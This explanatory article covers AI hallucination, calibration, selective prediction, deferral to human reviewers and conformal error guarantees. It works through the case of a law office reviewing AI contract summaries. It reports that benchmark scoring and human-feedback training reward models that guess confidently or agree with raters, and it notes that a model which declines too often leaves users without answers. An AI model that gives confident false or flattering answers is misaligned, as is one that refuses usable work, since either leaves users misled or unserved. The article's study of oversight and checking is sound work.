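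Tests of factual recall measure calibration more crudely, by whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't have the fact. In one such test, AA-Omniscience, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. The rest are mostly refusals. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reports June 2026 rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

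*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November the lowest hallucination rate among models that got at least 45% of questions right was 4.2%, for Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon. This rate is different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model that got exactly 45% of questions right with a 4.2% hallucination rate would decline about 53% of the questions, and about 5% of its answers would be wrong. If it got the same 45% right with an 86% hallucination rate, about half of its answers would be wrong.

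Newer versions of a model don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it couldn't look anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Kalai and colleagues trace much of this behaviour to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to select the ones that guess.

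The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)L points on average. This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), so guessing is worthwhile above 50% with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9. A test would need a penalty of 39, which raises the threshold to 97.5%, to encourage as much caution as the office's break-even rate requires.

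Scoring explains why false answers persist, but they begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Unlike grammar, strangers' birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the resulting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof assumes that the probabilities the model gives to text match those in its training data, which is also a form of calibration. The proof doesn't rule out a finished model that declines to answer or states its confidence accurately.

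The same researchers tested the argument about scoring in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. All four models got fewer questions right with the safeguard, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

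The experiment shows which scores would favour a safeguard, but nobody trained a model on the new scores, so it doesn't show that they would lead to better calibrated models. Even when told the stakes, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Confident errors have other explanations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. New scoring rules for public tests would not change what this training rewards. Some theorists argue that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* replies that a model can always decline to answer.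 That is true, but if the AI declines too often, the office is left without answers it can use.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well only when told the penalty for errors may still guess in ordinary use. Developers also decide how much weight to give a leaderboard. The spread on AA-Omniscience, from 4.2% to 94%, suggests that how much a model guesses depends heavily on developers' choices. This fits the incentive argument but doesn't prove it.

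### What readers infer from the wording

A good confidence figure helps only if the reader sees it, and most chatbots show just the answer and an explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared token probabilities from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with people's estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. The participants saw the models' answers and explanations but not the probabilities. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

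Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone who judges a contract summary by how thorough it looks. People did trust an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matched these phrases to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. With these responses, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

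Most participants were not experts, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions got no better, because recognising a doubtful answer didn't tell them the right one. The office's paralegals can open the contract whenever a summary looks doubtful. But matching the wording to the AI's confidence helps them only if that confidence is accurate, and the models in the study are now several generations old. The office can instead use its own records to label summaries. If 4% of summaries marked "sure" have turned out wrong, the paralegal should see that figure beside the next one, and check the summary.

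## Selective prediction: passing some outputs and referring the rest

If an office knows how often its AI is wrong at each level of confidence, software can pass the summaries that are probably right and refer the rest to a paralegal. Researchers call this selective prediction. It is a more exact version of checking flagged cases, because instead of relying on a flag, the office has to set the level of confidence below which a paralegal checks the summary.

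### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold for character-recognition machines. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule that a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. For the office, this means the system should refer any summary whose chance of error is above the break-even rate of 2.5%. For a contract where an error would cost $5,000, the threshold is 0.25%.

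A system's selective risk is the error rate among the outputs it passes. It usually falls as the system passes a smaller fraction of cases, called the share answered. Suppose the office ranks the month's 1,000 summaries by confidence and refers the least confident first. Four of the ten errors are in the bottom 50 summaries, two in the next 50, two in the next 100, one in the next 300 and one in the top 500.

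| Share answered | Errors passed | Selective risk | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1.00% | $5,000 |
| 95% | 6 | 0.63% | $3,900 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.44% | $3,600 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.25% | $3,800 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20% | $6,400 |
| 0% | 0 | – | $11,000 |

The cheapest policy refers 100 summaries. Checking the second group of 50 saves money because its error rate is 4%, but the next 100 have an error rate of 2%, which is too low to justify checking them. Selective risk is an average, so it can hide such differences. With no referrals it is 1%, which is below break-even, even though checking the worst 100 summaries saves money.

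Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. If the AI is calibrated, the office can therefore predict its selective risk without checking any summaries, by averaging the AI's stated chances of error for those it passes. If the AI is overconfident, that prediction will be too low.

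An office that can't put a dollar value on an error can set a maximum selective risk and let the AI answer as many cases as possible within that limit. It can also fix the share of cases the AI answers, perhaps because it has only one paralegal to handle the rest, and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and refer those above a cutoff. When the share is fixed, the AI's confidence only has to put the cases in the right order.

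### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A maximum selective risk is harder to enforce because the office has to estimate the risk from a limited number of checked summaries. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The method needs a reference set, a collection of past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong.

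The method sorts the reference set by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the outputs above the threshold and calculates the highest true error rate that is plausible given that count. When there are no errors, this is the same calculation as for a run of clean checks. If the result is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold, which would let more outputs pass; otherwise it tries a higher one. Each attempt is another chance for a threshold to meet the target by luck, so the method divides the permitted probability of a false guarantee among the attempts.

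This precaution increases the number of error-free summaries the guarantee requires. Suppose the office wants 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the summaries it passes are wrong. If the threshold were fixed in advance, 598 error-free summaries above it would be enough. Searching for a threshold in a reference set of 2,000 takes 11 attempts, which raises the number to 1,077. The guarantee assumes that new contracts come from the same source as those in the reference set.

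Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers. One network misclassified about 6.5% of the small photographs in a standard set called CIFAR-10. With an error limit of 1%, it classified 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which has many more categories, their better network classified 65% of images with a limit of 10%, 49% with a limit of 5%, and 26% with a limit of 2%. The error rate on new images stayed below the calculated bound in all 38 tests.

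The bound holds even with a poor confidence score, but the system becomes less useful. When one ImageNet network answered 60% of images, about 10% of its answers were wrong with one confidence score and over 20% with another.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, whoever receives it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for an expert who is better at some cases than others. If referrals carry no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to refer a case only when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

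The office should therefore use a different detection rate for each kind of contract. Suppose one summary has a 5% chance of error, but the paralegal catches only 30% of errors in summaries of that kind of contract. Checking it costs $10 and prevents $7.50 of expected loss, so the office should pass it. Another summary has a 3% chance of error, and the paralegal catches 90% of errors in its kind. Checking that one prevents $13.50 of expected loss, so the office should refer it. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would refer the first summary before the second. If the first contract matters, the office should find a lawyer who understands it to check the summary.

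Mozannar and Sontag also train the model and the referral rule together. In their illustration, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the cases has to fit both groups, so it fits neither well. If it is trained together with the referral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and refer the rest to the expert. The training treats "refer" as one more possible answer, which counts as correct only on examples the expert got right.

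This requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to choose which cases to show the expert, so that fewer are needed. An office that buys its AI usually can't retrain it, but it can still record which errors its paralegals miss and adjust its referrals.

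### Accept, reject or ask

A system that can produce another draft can also discard a bad one without showing it to anyone. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with two kinds of check. The weak verifier, such as a second AI model, takes few resources but is unreliable. It gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. The strong verifier, such as a person, takes more resources, and the theory assumes its verdict is correct. Based on the weak score, the system accepts the answer, rejects it, or sends it to the strong verifier.

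Suppose w is a calibrated estimate of the chance that a summary is right. Wrongly rejecting a good summary wastes the $35 that a paralegal charges to write a new one. The expected costs are:

- accept: $500 × (1 − w)
- reject: $35 × w
- ask: $10, if the paralegal never misses an error

As w rises, accepting gets cheaper and rejecting gets more expensive, while the cost of asking stays the same. Rejecting is therefore cheapest when w is below about 0.29, asking is cheapest between that point and 0.98, and accepting is cheapest above 0.98. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when the score is calibrated, at least one optimal policy always has this form, with one threshold for rejecting and a higher one for accepting. The range where asking is cheapest can disappear, as it would here if a check cost more than about $33.

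As with any confidence score, calibration alone doesn't make the weak verifier useful. The savings come when its scores are near 0 or 1, which the paper calls sharpness.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Real scores are often miscalibrated, and the mix of cases changes. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that assumes nothing about calibration or the mix of cases and adjusts its thresholds as results come in. The user sets a limit, α, on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check, and another, β, on the share of right answers that it rejects without one.

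Unlike a limit on selective risk, α limits the share of wrong answers that are passed. With α at 15%, the office might pass 1.5 faulty summaries a month if its AI produced ten faulty ones, and 45 if it produced 300.

Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, the accept threshold goes up if the answer had scored above it and down slightly if it had not. The steps are sized so that the threshold settles where a share α of wrong answers score above it. The reject threshold works the same way with right answers and β.

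The system sends every answer in the middle zone to the strong verifier, along with a small random share of the other answers, including ones it would have accepted. If it checks one in 20 of those other answers, each result counts 20 times as much in the adjustment because it also represents 19 unchecked answers.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted is no more than α plus a margin. When N wrong answers have arrived and the system checks at least a share q of the answers in every zone, the largest part of the margin is often

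√(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)).

The guarantee holds for any stream of questions and any weak verifier, but the office would wait a long time to benefit. With 95% confidence and one random check in 20, this term alone stays above 100% until about 175 faulty summaries have arrived, which takes nearly a year and a half at ten a month. It would take 146 years to fall to ten percentage points. The guarantee is better suited to a service that handles thousands of wrong answers a day.

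### Why accepted outputs still need random checks

The random checks are the system's only source of information about the answers it accepts, even though they go to the answers most likely to be right. Without them, if a change in the AI pushed nearly every score above the accept threshold, the system would accept nearly everything, checking would stop, and the threshold would never move again.

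The office could see the same scores and the same results from referred summaries in two different months, even if all 900 accepted summaries were right in the first month and 200 of the 900 were wrong in the second. If nobody checks accepted summaries, any rule for accepting them has to treat the two months alike, so it can't guarantee a limit on errors in the second.

This is a formal argument against ever reducing checks to zero, however good the record so far. It applies when the office has no other source of information and isn't willing to assume that the system stays the same. Client complaints are one such source, but they come late and some errors never lead to a complaint. The argument doesn't establish how many checks are enough.

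A small number of checks can be quite effective at detecting a large rise in the error rate. Checking one in 20 of the 900 summaries accepted each month means 45 checks, which cost $450. If an update raised the error rate among accepted summaries from 0.44% to 10%, the paralegal would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error within a month.

### How much checking the method saves

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, another AI model scored each move, and a program with access to the solution served as the strong verifier. When the strong verifier checked every move, the models solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both error limits at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, 46% fewer. Reducing checks further lowered the solve rate more sharply. With limits of 10%, the algorithm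 solved 39.0% with 1.24 checks, and with no strong checks, the models solved 33.6%.

The AI was wrong most often on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and the savings there were smaller. Checking everything gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks per problem, while the algorithm reached 60% with 2. It lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and saved 29% of the strong checks, whereas in Sudoku it lost 1.1 points and saved 46%. The weak verifier was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on these MATH problems, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.88 on easy ones.

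These are small tests with old models, and the strong verifiers were given the right answers, while a paralegal has only the contract. The error limits are also averages over all cases, so an office could meet them while accepting most of the faulty lease summaries.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the algorithm to several weak verifiers with different costs. For each answer, the algorithm picks one at random, favouring verifiers that cost less and whose scores have matched the strong verifier's verdicts. Each weak verifier has its own pair of thresholds. In the experiments, the two weak verifiers cost 10% and 20% as much as a strong check. On MATH, the algorithm chose the cheaper one 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% for hard ones.

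With both error limits at 20%, the pooled method solved 73.3% of the MATH problems, using an average of 0.31 strong checks per answer. The original algorithm solved 67.8% with the cheaper verifier, using 0.37 checks per answer, and 69.8% with the more expensive one, using 0.34. It accepted 77% and 58% of wrong answers respectively, far above the limit, while the pooled method accepted 16%. The theorem probably allows such overshoots because its margin is wide on short streams, which is a reason not to treat the chosen limit as a guarantee. Hajihashemi and Shen also told the pooled method whether the AI's other attempts at the question agreed with the answer. Some of the improvement may come from that extra signal rather than from choosing between verifiers.

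### When referrals overload or mislead the reviewer

All these methods send people the cases that are hardest for the AI, which may be hard for people too. Suppose the paralegal catches only 30% of errors in the 100 referred summaries instead of 80%. The monthly cost rises from $3,600 to $5,100, slightly more than with no review. But people tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are more common, and 6% of the referred summaries are wrong instead of 1%. The office can't tell which effect is stronger without measuring the share of errors the paralegal catches in the referred summaries.

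The number of referrals also matters. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' referral rule estimates an expert's accuracy from recent results instead of treating it as fixed, so the system refers less to someone who is currently doing badly. This beat the standard method in tests with simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models accuracy as depending on how many cases the person has already handled, so each referral can make the next ones less reliable.

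When a reviewer is tired, both approaches let the AI decide more cases alone. That may be sensible for urgent decisions, but a contract summary can usually wait, and the office would do better to leave it until the next morning. The office should also monitor the number of referrals, because with a fixed threshold, an update that made the AI less confident could increase them from 100 a month to 400.

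Referring a case can also change what people decide. Most estimates of how well selective prediction works assume that someone who receives a referred case will judge it as if there were no AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption with photographs from wildlife cameras. Participants looked at 80 images that an AI had referred and judged whether each contained an animal. They were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had guessed.

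In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. On the decisions where the AI was nearly always wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

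But clinicians who saw this message left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI's prediction could be positive or negative, but some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This happened even though the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which made the referrals much better targeted than a real system's would be.

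The wildlife AI withheld its whole answer, whereas the medical AI withheld some predictions and showed others for the same patient. A contract summary that gives the notice period and renewal date but leaves the liability cap blank is more like the medical case, and a hurried paralegal could take the blank to mean that the contract has no cap. The office can guard against this by requiring the paralegal to enter either the cap or "no cap", with the number of the clause they checked.

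## Conformal methods: guarantees on the outputs that pass

Before the office lets summaries through unread, it wants a limit on how many of them are wrong. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that set such limits by ranking new outputs against past ones that someone has marked right or wrong. The methods work with any AI, however badly calibrated, and don't depend on how its errors arise, but they do assume that the new cases resemble the old ones in a precise sense.

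### Why a ranking gives a guarantee

The basic method, split conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. Suppose the office wants the set to contain the correct notice period for 90% of contracts.

1. A paralegal looks up the correct notice period in 199 contracts, which become the reference set.
2. The office scores each correct answer by how unlikely the AI found it, for example as 1 minus the probability the AI gave it.
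3. The office sorts the 199 scores and takes the 180th smallest as its threshold. In general, with n reference cases and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new contract, the office scores every candidate notice period and keeps those at or below the threshold.

A clear contract might produce a set containing only "90 days", and an ambiguous one might produce "30 days", "60 days" and "90 days".

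To see why this works, we can imagine ranking the unknown score of the new contract's correct answer with the 199 reference scores. If the 200 contracts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probabilities, and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It therefore has a 180/200 chance of being among the lowest 180, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This probability, 90%, is called the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the AI is inaccurate, but a poor AI produces longer sets. The size of the reference set limits the guarantee, because 199 cases can't support coverage above 199/200, or 99.5%.

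### Several drafts, or a shorter one

Possible contract summaries, unlike plausible notice periods, are too numerous to list, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling. The AI writes one draft after another, and a program discards any draft that seems poor or too similar to one it has kept. The program stops when the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable draft is high enough. The reference set determines the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence. The user chooses δ and ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the reference set yields thresholds for which at least a share 1 − ε of new sets contain an acceptable draft.

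In one illustration, the first two drafts of a chest X-ray report mention abnormalities that aren't there, and the third is acceptable. The guarantee may save a doctor who receives this set some writing, but the doctor still has to check the drafts to work out which one to use.

The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single answer, shortened until it is probably correct. A program splits the answer into separate claims, scores its confidence in each and removes those below a threshold. For each answer in a reference set, the method finds the lowest threshold at and above which all remaining claims are correct. It then ranks these thresholds to set the one for new answers, as in split conformal prediction, so that a new answer has at least a 1 − α chance of containing no false claims after trimming. With GPT-4, trimming raised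 the share of wholly correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies and from 75% to 95% on maths problems, while keeping most of the claims.

An answer with no claims left also counts as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict limits often left answers empty or too thin to be useful. Trimming suits the office badly because an omitted liability cap counts as an error there, so removing a cap that the AI was unsure about makes a possible error certain. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards text with high confidence scores instead of deleting claims afterwards. This kept to the chosen level of factuality and produced more useful answers than trimming, especially when the claims depended on one another.

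### Selecting the outputs that pass

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects the outputs that people can use without checking and leaves every output unchanged. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad outputs among those that pass.

Coverage doesn't provide this limit, because the 90% applies to all the contracts together. Suppose the office accepts every contract whose set contains a single notice period and checks the rest. If 400 of 1,000 sets contain a single answer, all 100 of the expected failures could be among them, and a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong.

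To use the method of Gui and colleagues, the office needs past summaries marked good or bad. It uses some of them to train a small program that predicts whether a summary is good, from signs such as whether the AI gives the same answer when asked again. The others form the reference set of size n. The program scores each new summary, and the summary's p-value is

p = (1 + number of bad reference outputs scoring at least as high) / (n + 1).

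If two bad outputs in a reference set of 199 score at least as high as the new summary, then p = 3/200, or 1.5%. A low p-value means that few outputs known to be bad scored as high as the new one.

A p-value of 3/200 means that a new summary has at most a 1.5% chance of both being bad and getting a p-value this low. It is not the probability that the summary is bad. A bad summary gets a p-value of 3/200 or less only if it is one of the three highest-scoring bad outputs among all 200. If the 200 are exchangeable, the new summary has at most a 3/200 chance of being one of those three.

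Among 1,000 new summaries, the office should therefore allow for 15 bad ones with p-values of 1.5% or less. Whether 15 is too many depends on how many good summaries pass with them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once, takes this into account. The office sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, and passes the first k summaries.

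Suppose the AI gets 5% of summaries wrong, ten of the 199 reference summaries are bad, and the office sets α at 2.5%. The table shows some of the possible cutoffs.

| Bad reference summaries scoring at least as high | p-value | New summaries with this p-value or lower | Bad ones to allow for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 350 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 640 | 15 | 2.3% |
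| 3 | 2.0% | 720 | 20 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

The office passes 640 summaries and checks the other 360. If the AI got only 1% wrong, the reference set would typically contain two bad summaries. No p-value could then exceed 1.5%, so all 1,000 would pass.

Like selective risk, the false discovery rate is an average over the whole group. The 140 summaries added in the third row include about five bad ones, an error rate of 3.6%, so the office would save money by checking those as well.

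### Old experiments and newer ones

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two models that are now very old. An answer counted as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The average share of bad answers among those that passed stayed within every limit they tried. With a limit of 5%, about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat passed. Almost nothing passed from OPT-13B, which got about half the questions wrong. A simpler rule, passing any answer that the model rated at least 95% likely to be right, produced a share of bad answers above the limit and let through fewer good answers.

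They also tested it on chest X-ray reports written by a model they had adapted for the task. A program called CheXbert extracted 14 findings from each report, and the report counted as good if at least 12 matched those from the radiologist's report. The method again stayed within its limits, although a smaller share of the good reports passed. But a report could miss two of a patient's conditions and still count as good. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's results can differ from human evaluations.

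The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the reference set is marked. If the office's paralegal misses a random fifth of the bad reference summaries, a limit of 2.5% actually allows about 3.1%.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, tested a close variant of the method on newer models. They calculate p-values from only the bad reference outputs, then relax the Benjamini-Hochberg step to allow for an AI that is usually right. These two changes nearly cancel, so their rule is almost the same as that of Gui and colleagues. The paper's large gains over the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure are therefore not gains over the earlier method.

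The results show how much depends on the confidence score. With an error limit of 5%, 95% of the answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 passed on a set of 500 maths problems, and 4.7% of those were wrong. Little filtering was needed, because only 5.2% of all the model's answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 6.0% wrong on harder problems, but only 51% of its answers passed.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula that puts this loss in perspective. If an AI's error rate μ is above the limit α, any method that keeps to the limit must refer at least a share

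(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the outputs. It reaches this minimum only if every output it refers is wrong. For the DeepSeek model the minimum is about 1%, but the method referred 49%, because the score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A better score can recover much of the difference. For another Qwen model with a limit of 2.5%, Huang and colleagues replaced a score based on token probabilities with agreement among repeated answers. The share of right answers that passed rose from 27% to 95%, partly because the answers themselves were more accurate.

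A method can also keep to its error limit by passing almost no outputs, because only outputs that pass count toward the limit. Kotte used three methods to look for thresholds that would guarantee an error limit of 20% or less, across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. The most successful method found one in only 80 combinations, mostly on easy tasks. Anyone offered such a guarantee should ask what share of outputs passes.

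### An average that one office may not get

The false discovery rate is an average over many possible reference sets and batches, but an office has only one of each. Huang and colleagues repeated an experiment 1,000 times with a limit of 10% and 1,000 reference answers. The share of wrong answers among those that passed exceeded the limit in 48% of runs, although it exceeded 11.4% in only a tenth of them. With 100 reference answers, it exceeded 13.9% in a tenth of runs.

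A guarantee that holds on average can be weak when the reference set contains no bad outputs. Every new summary then has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), so with a limit of 2.5%, 39 clean reference summaries are enough for everything to pass. By comparison, ruling out an error rate of 2.5% with 95% confidence takes 119 clean checks. An AI that gets 5% of summaries wrong would produce 39 clean ones about 14% of the time, and the office would pass all its summaries at twice the intended error rate. The guarantee still holds on average because the office would have passed fewer summaries with other reference sets. Huang and colleagues saw this happen on a coding test with a limit of 1%. When 100 reference answers contained no errors, every new answer passed, and 1.56% were wrong.

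An office that wants a limit for its own reference set can use the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, which limits selective risk with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee is stronger, but fewer outputs pass. On a general-knowledge test with a limit of 10%, this method passed 65% of Qwen3-32B's answers, compared with 72% for Huang and colleagues' method. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two newer alternatives, COIN and LEC. COIN also limits the error rate with high probability, while LEC is less conservative because it controls an expected value.

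The error rate can also be within the limit overall but above it for one kind of case, as it was for questions about machine learning in another test by Huang and colleagues. Applying the method separately to each group, with its own reference set, solves this. With a limit of 2.5%, nothing in a group can pass until the group has at least 39 reference summaries. The office's 15 contract templates would need at least 585 in total, at a cost of $5,850. The method can't guarantee the limit for each individual contract, however large the reference set, because the set contains no other copies of that contract to compare it with. Such a guarantee would need assumptions about how errors on similar contracts are related.

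The Benjamini-Hochberg step also causes a practical problem, because whether a summary passes depends on the others in its batch. In the example, a summary with a p-value of 1.5% passes only if at least 600 of the 1,000 have p-values that low, so the office would have to hold its summaries until the end of the month. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) applies the approach of Gui and colleagues to answers that arrive one at a time. The method may later reject an answer it had accepted, but a late rejection is of little use if the office has already sent the summary to a client.

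### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Every guarantee so far fails if the reference set and the new outputs are not exchangeable. This can happen because the contracts change or because the vendor runs the model differently. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same. They changed only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers, and the quantization, which rounds the model's internal numbers to save memory.

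In one test, eight small models answered hard multiple-choice questions with a low temperature and heavy rounding. When the reference set used the same settings, coverage was 90.2%, against a target of 90%. When it used other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case. Other mismatches did little harm, and some raised coverage above the target, so an office couldn't predict the effect of a change without testing it. One remedy is to calculate a threshold for each of the 12 combinations of settings and use the highest. This keeps the guarantee for all 12, but it makes the sets longer and doesn't extend to untested settings.

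Trimmed answers are vulnerable in the same way. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied those thresholds to another model's answers, the share of wholly correct answers could fall below the target, most noticeably on maths problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the reference set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers with no claims at all.

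Some changes in the inputs raise the error rate less. Huang and colleagues set a threshold on ordinary photographs and then applied it to brightened ones. Brightening lowered the image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 53%, but with the limit on errors among passing labels set at 10%, only about 12% of those labels were wrong. The classifier was probably less confident about many of the images it now got wrong, so their labels didn't pass.

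The office can avoid much of this problem by drawing its reference set from the batch it wants to pass. If a paralegal checks a random 199 of this month's 1,000 summaries, those 199 and the other 801 are exchangeable, even if the vendor changed something last month. The checks cost $1,990 a month. At an error rate of 5%, they would be worth making anyway.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for deciding which items in a batch need an expert. Experts first label a random sample of the batch. For each level of AI uncertainty, the method uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the errors that would remain if experts labelled everything at or above that level. Experts then label everything at or above the highest level that keeps the bound within a chosen limit on the share of errors. Assuming that the experts are right, the finished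 batch meets that limit with 95% probability. The method treats the batch as fixed and relies only on the randomness of the sample, so it doesn't need past and future cases to be exchangeable.

With an error limit of 5%, the method saved 14% of the expert labels when GPT-4o classified news articles by political bias, 18% when it looked for misinformation, and 28% when it judged headlines about global warming. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each news article raised the saving on political bias to 42%. Both models are old, and GPT-4o alone got 38% of the political-bias labels wrong.

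The 5% error limit applies to the whole batch, including the labels from experts. In the political-bias task, GPT-4o supplied 14% of the labels when it was the only model used, so more than a third of its labels could be wrong without exceeding the limit. That may be acceptable to an office budgeting for its total losses, but not to a client who receives one of the unchecked summaries.

### Thresholds that follow the results

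Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for cases that arrive in sequence and may change over time. The method makes the threshold stricter after an error and slightly looser after a success, so that the long-run error rate settles near the limit. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the error rate can exceed the limit in one month if it is lower in others.

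When Kotte applies this idea to passing outputs, a referred output counts as having no error, so the method controls errors as a share of all outputs, not of those that pass. If the office passed 100 of 1,000 summaries and 25 of the 100 were wrong, it would meet a 2.5% limit even though a quarter of the unread summaries were wrong.

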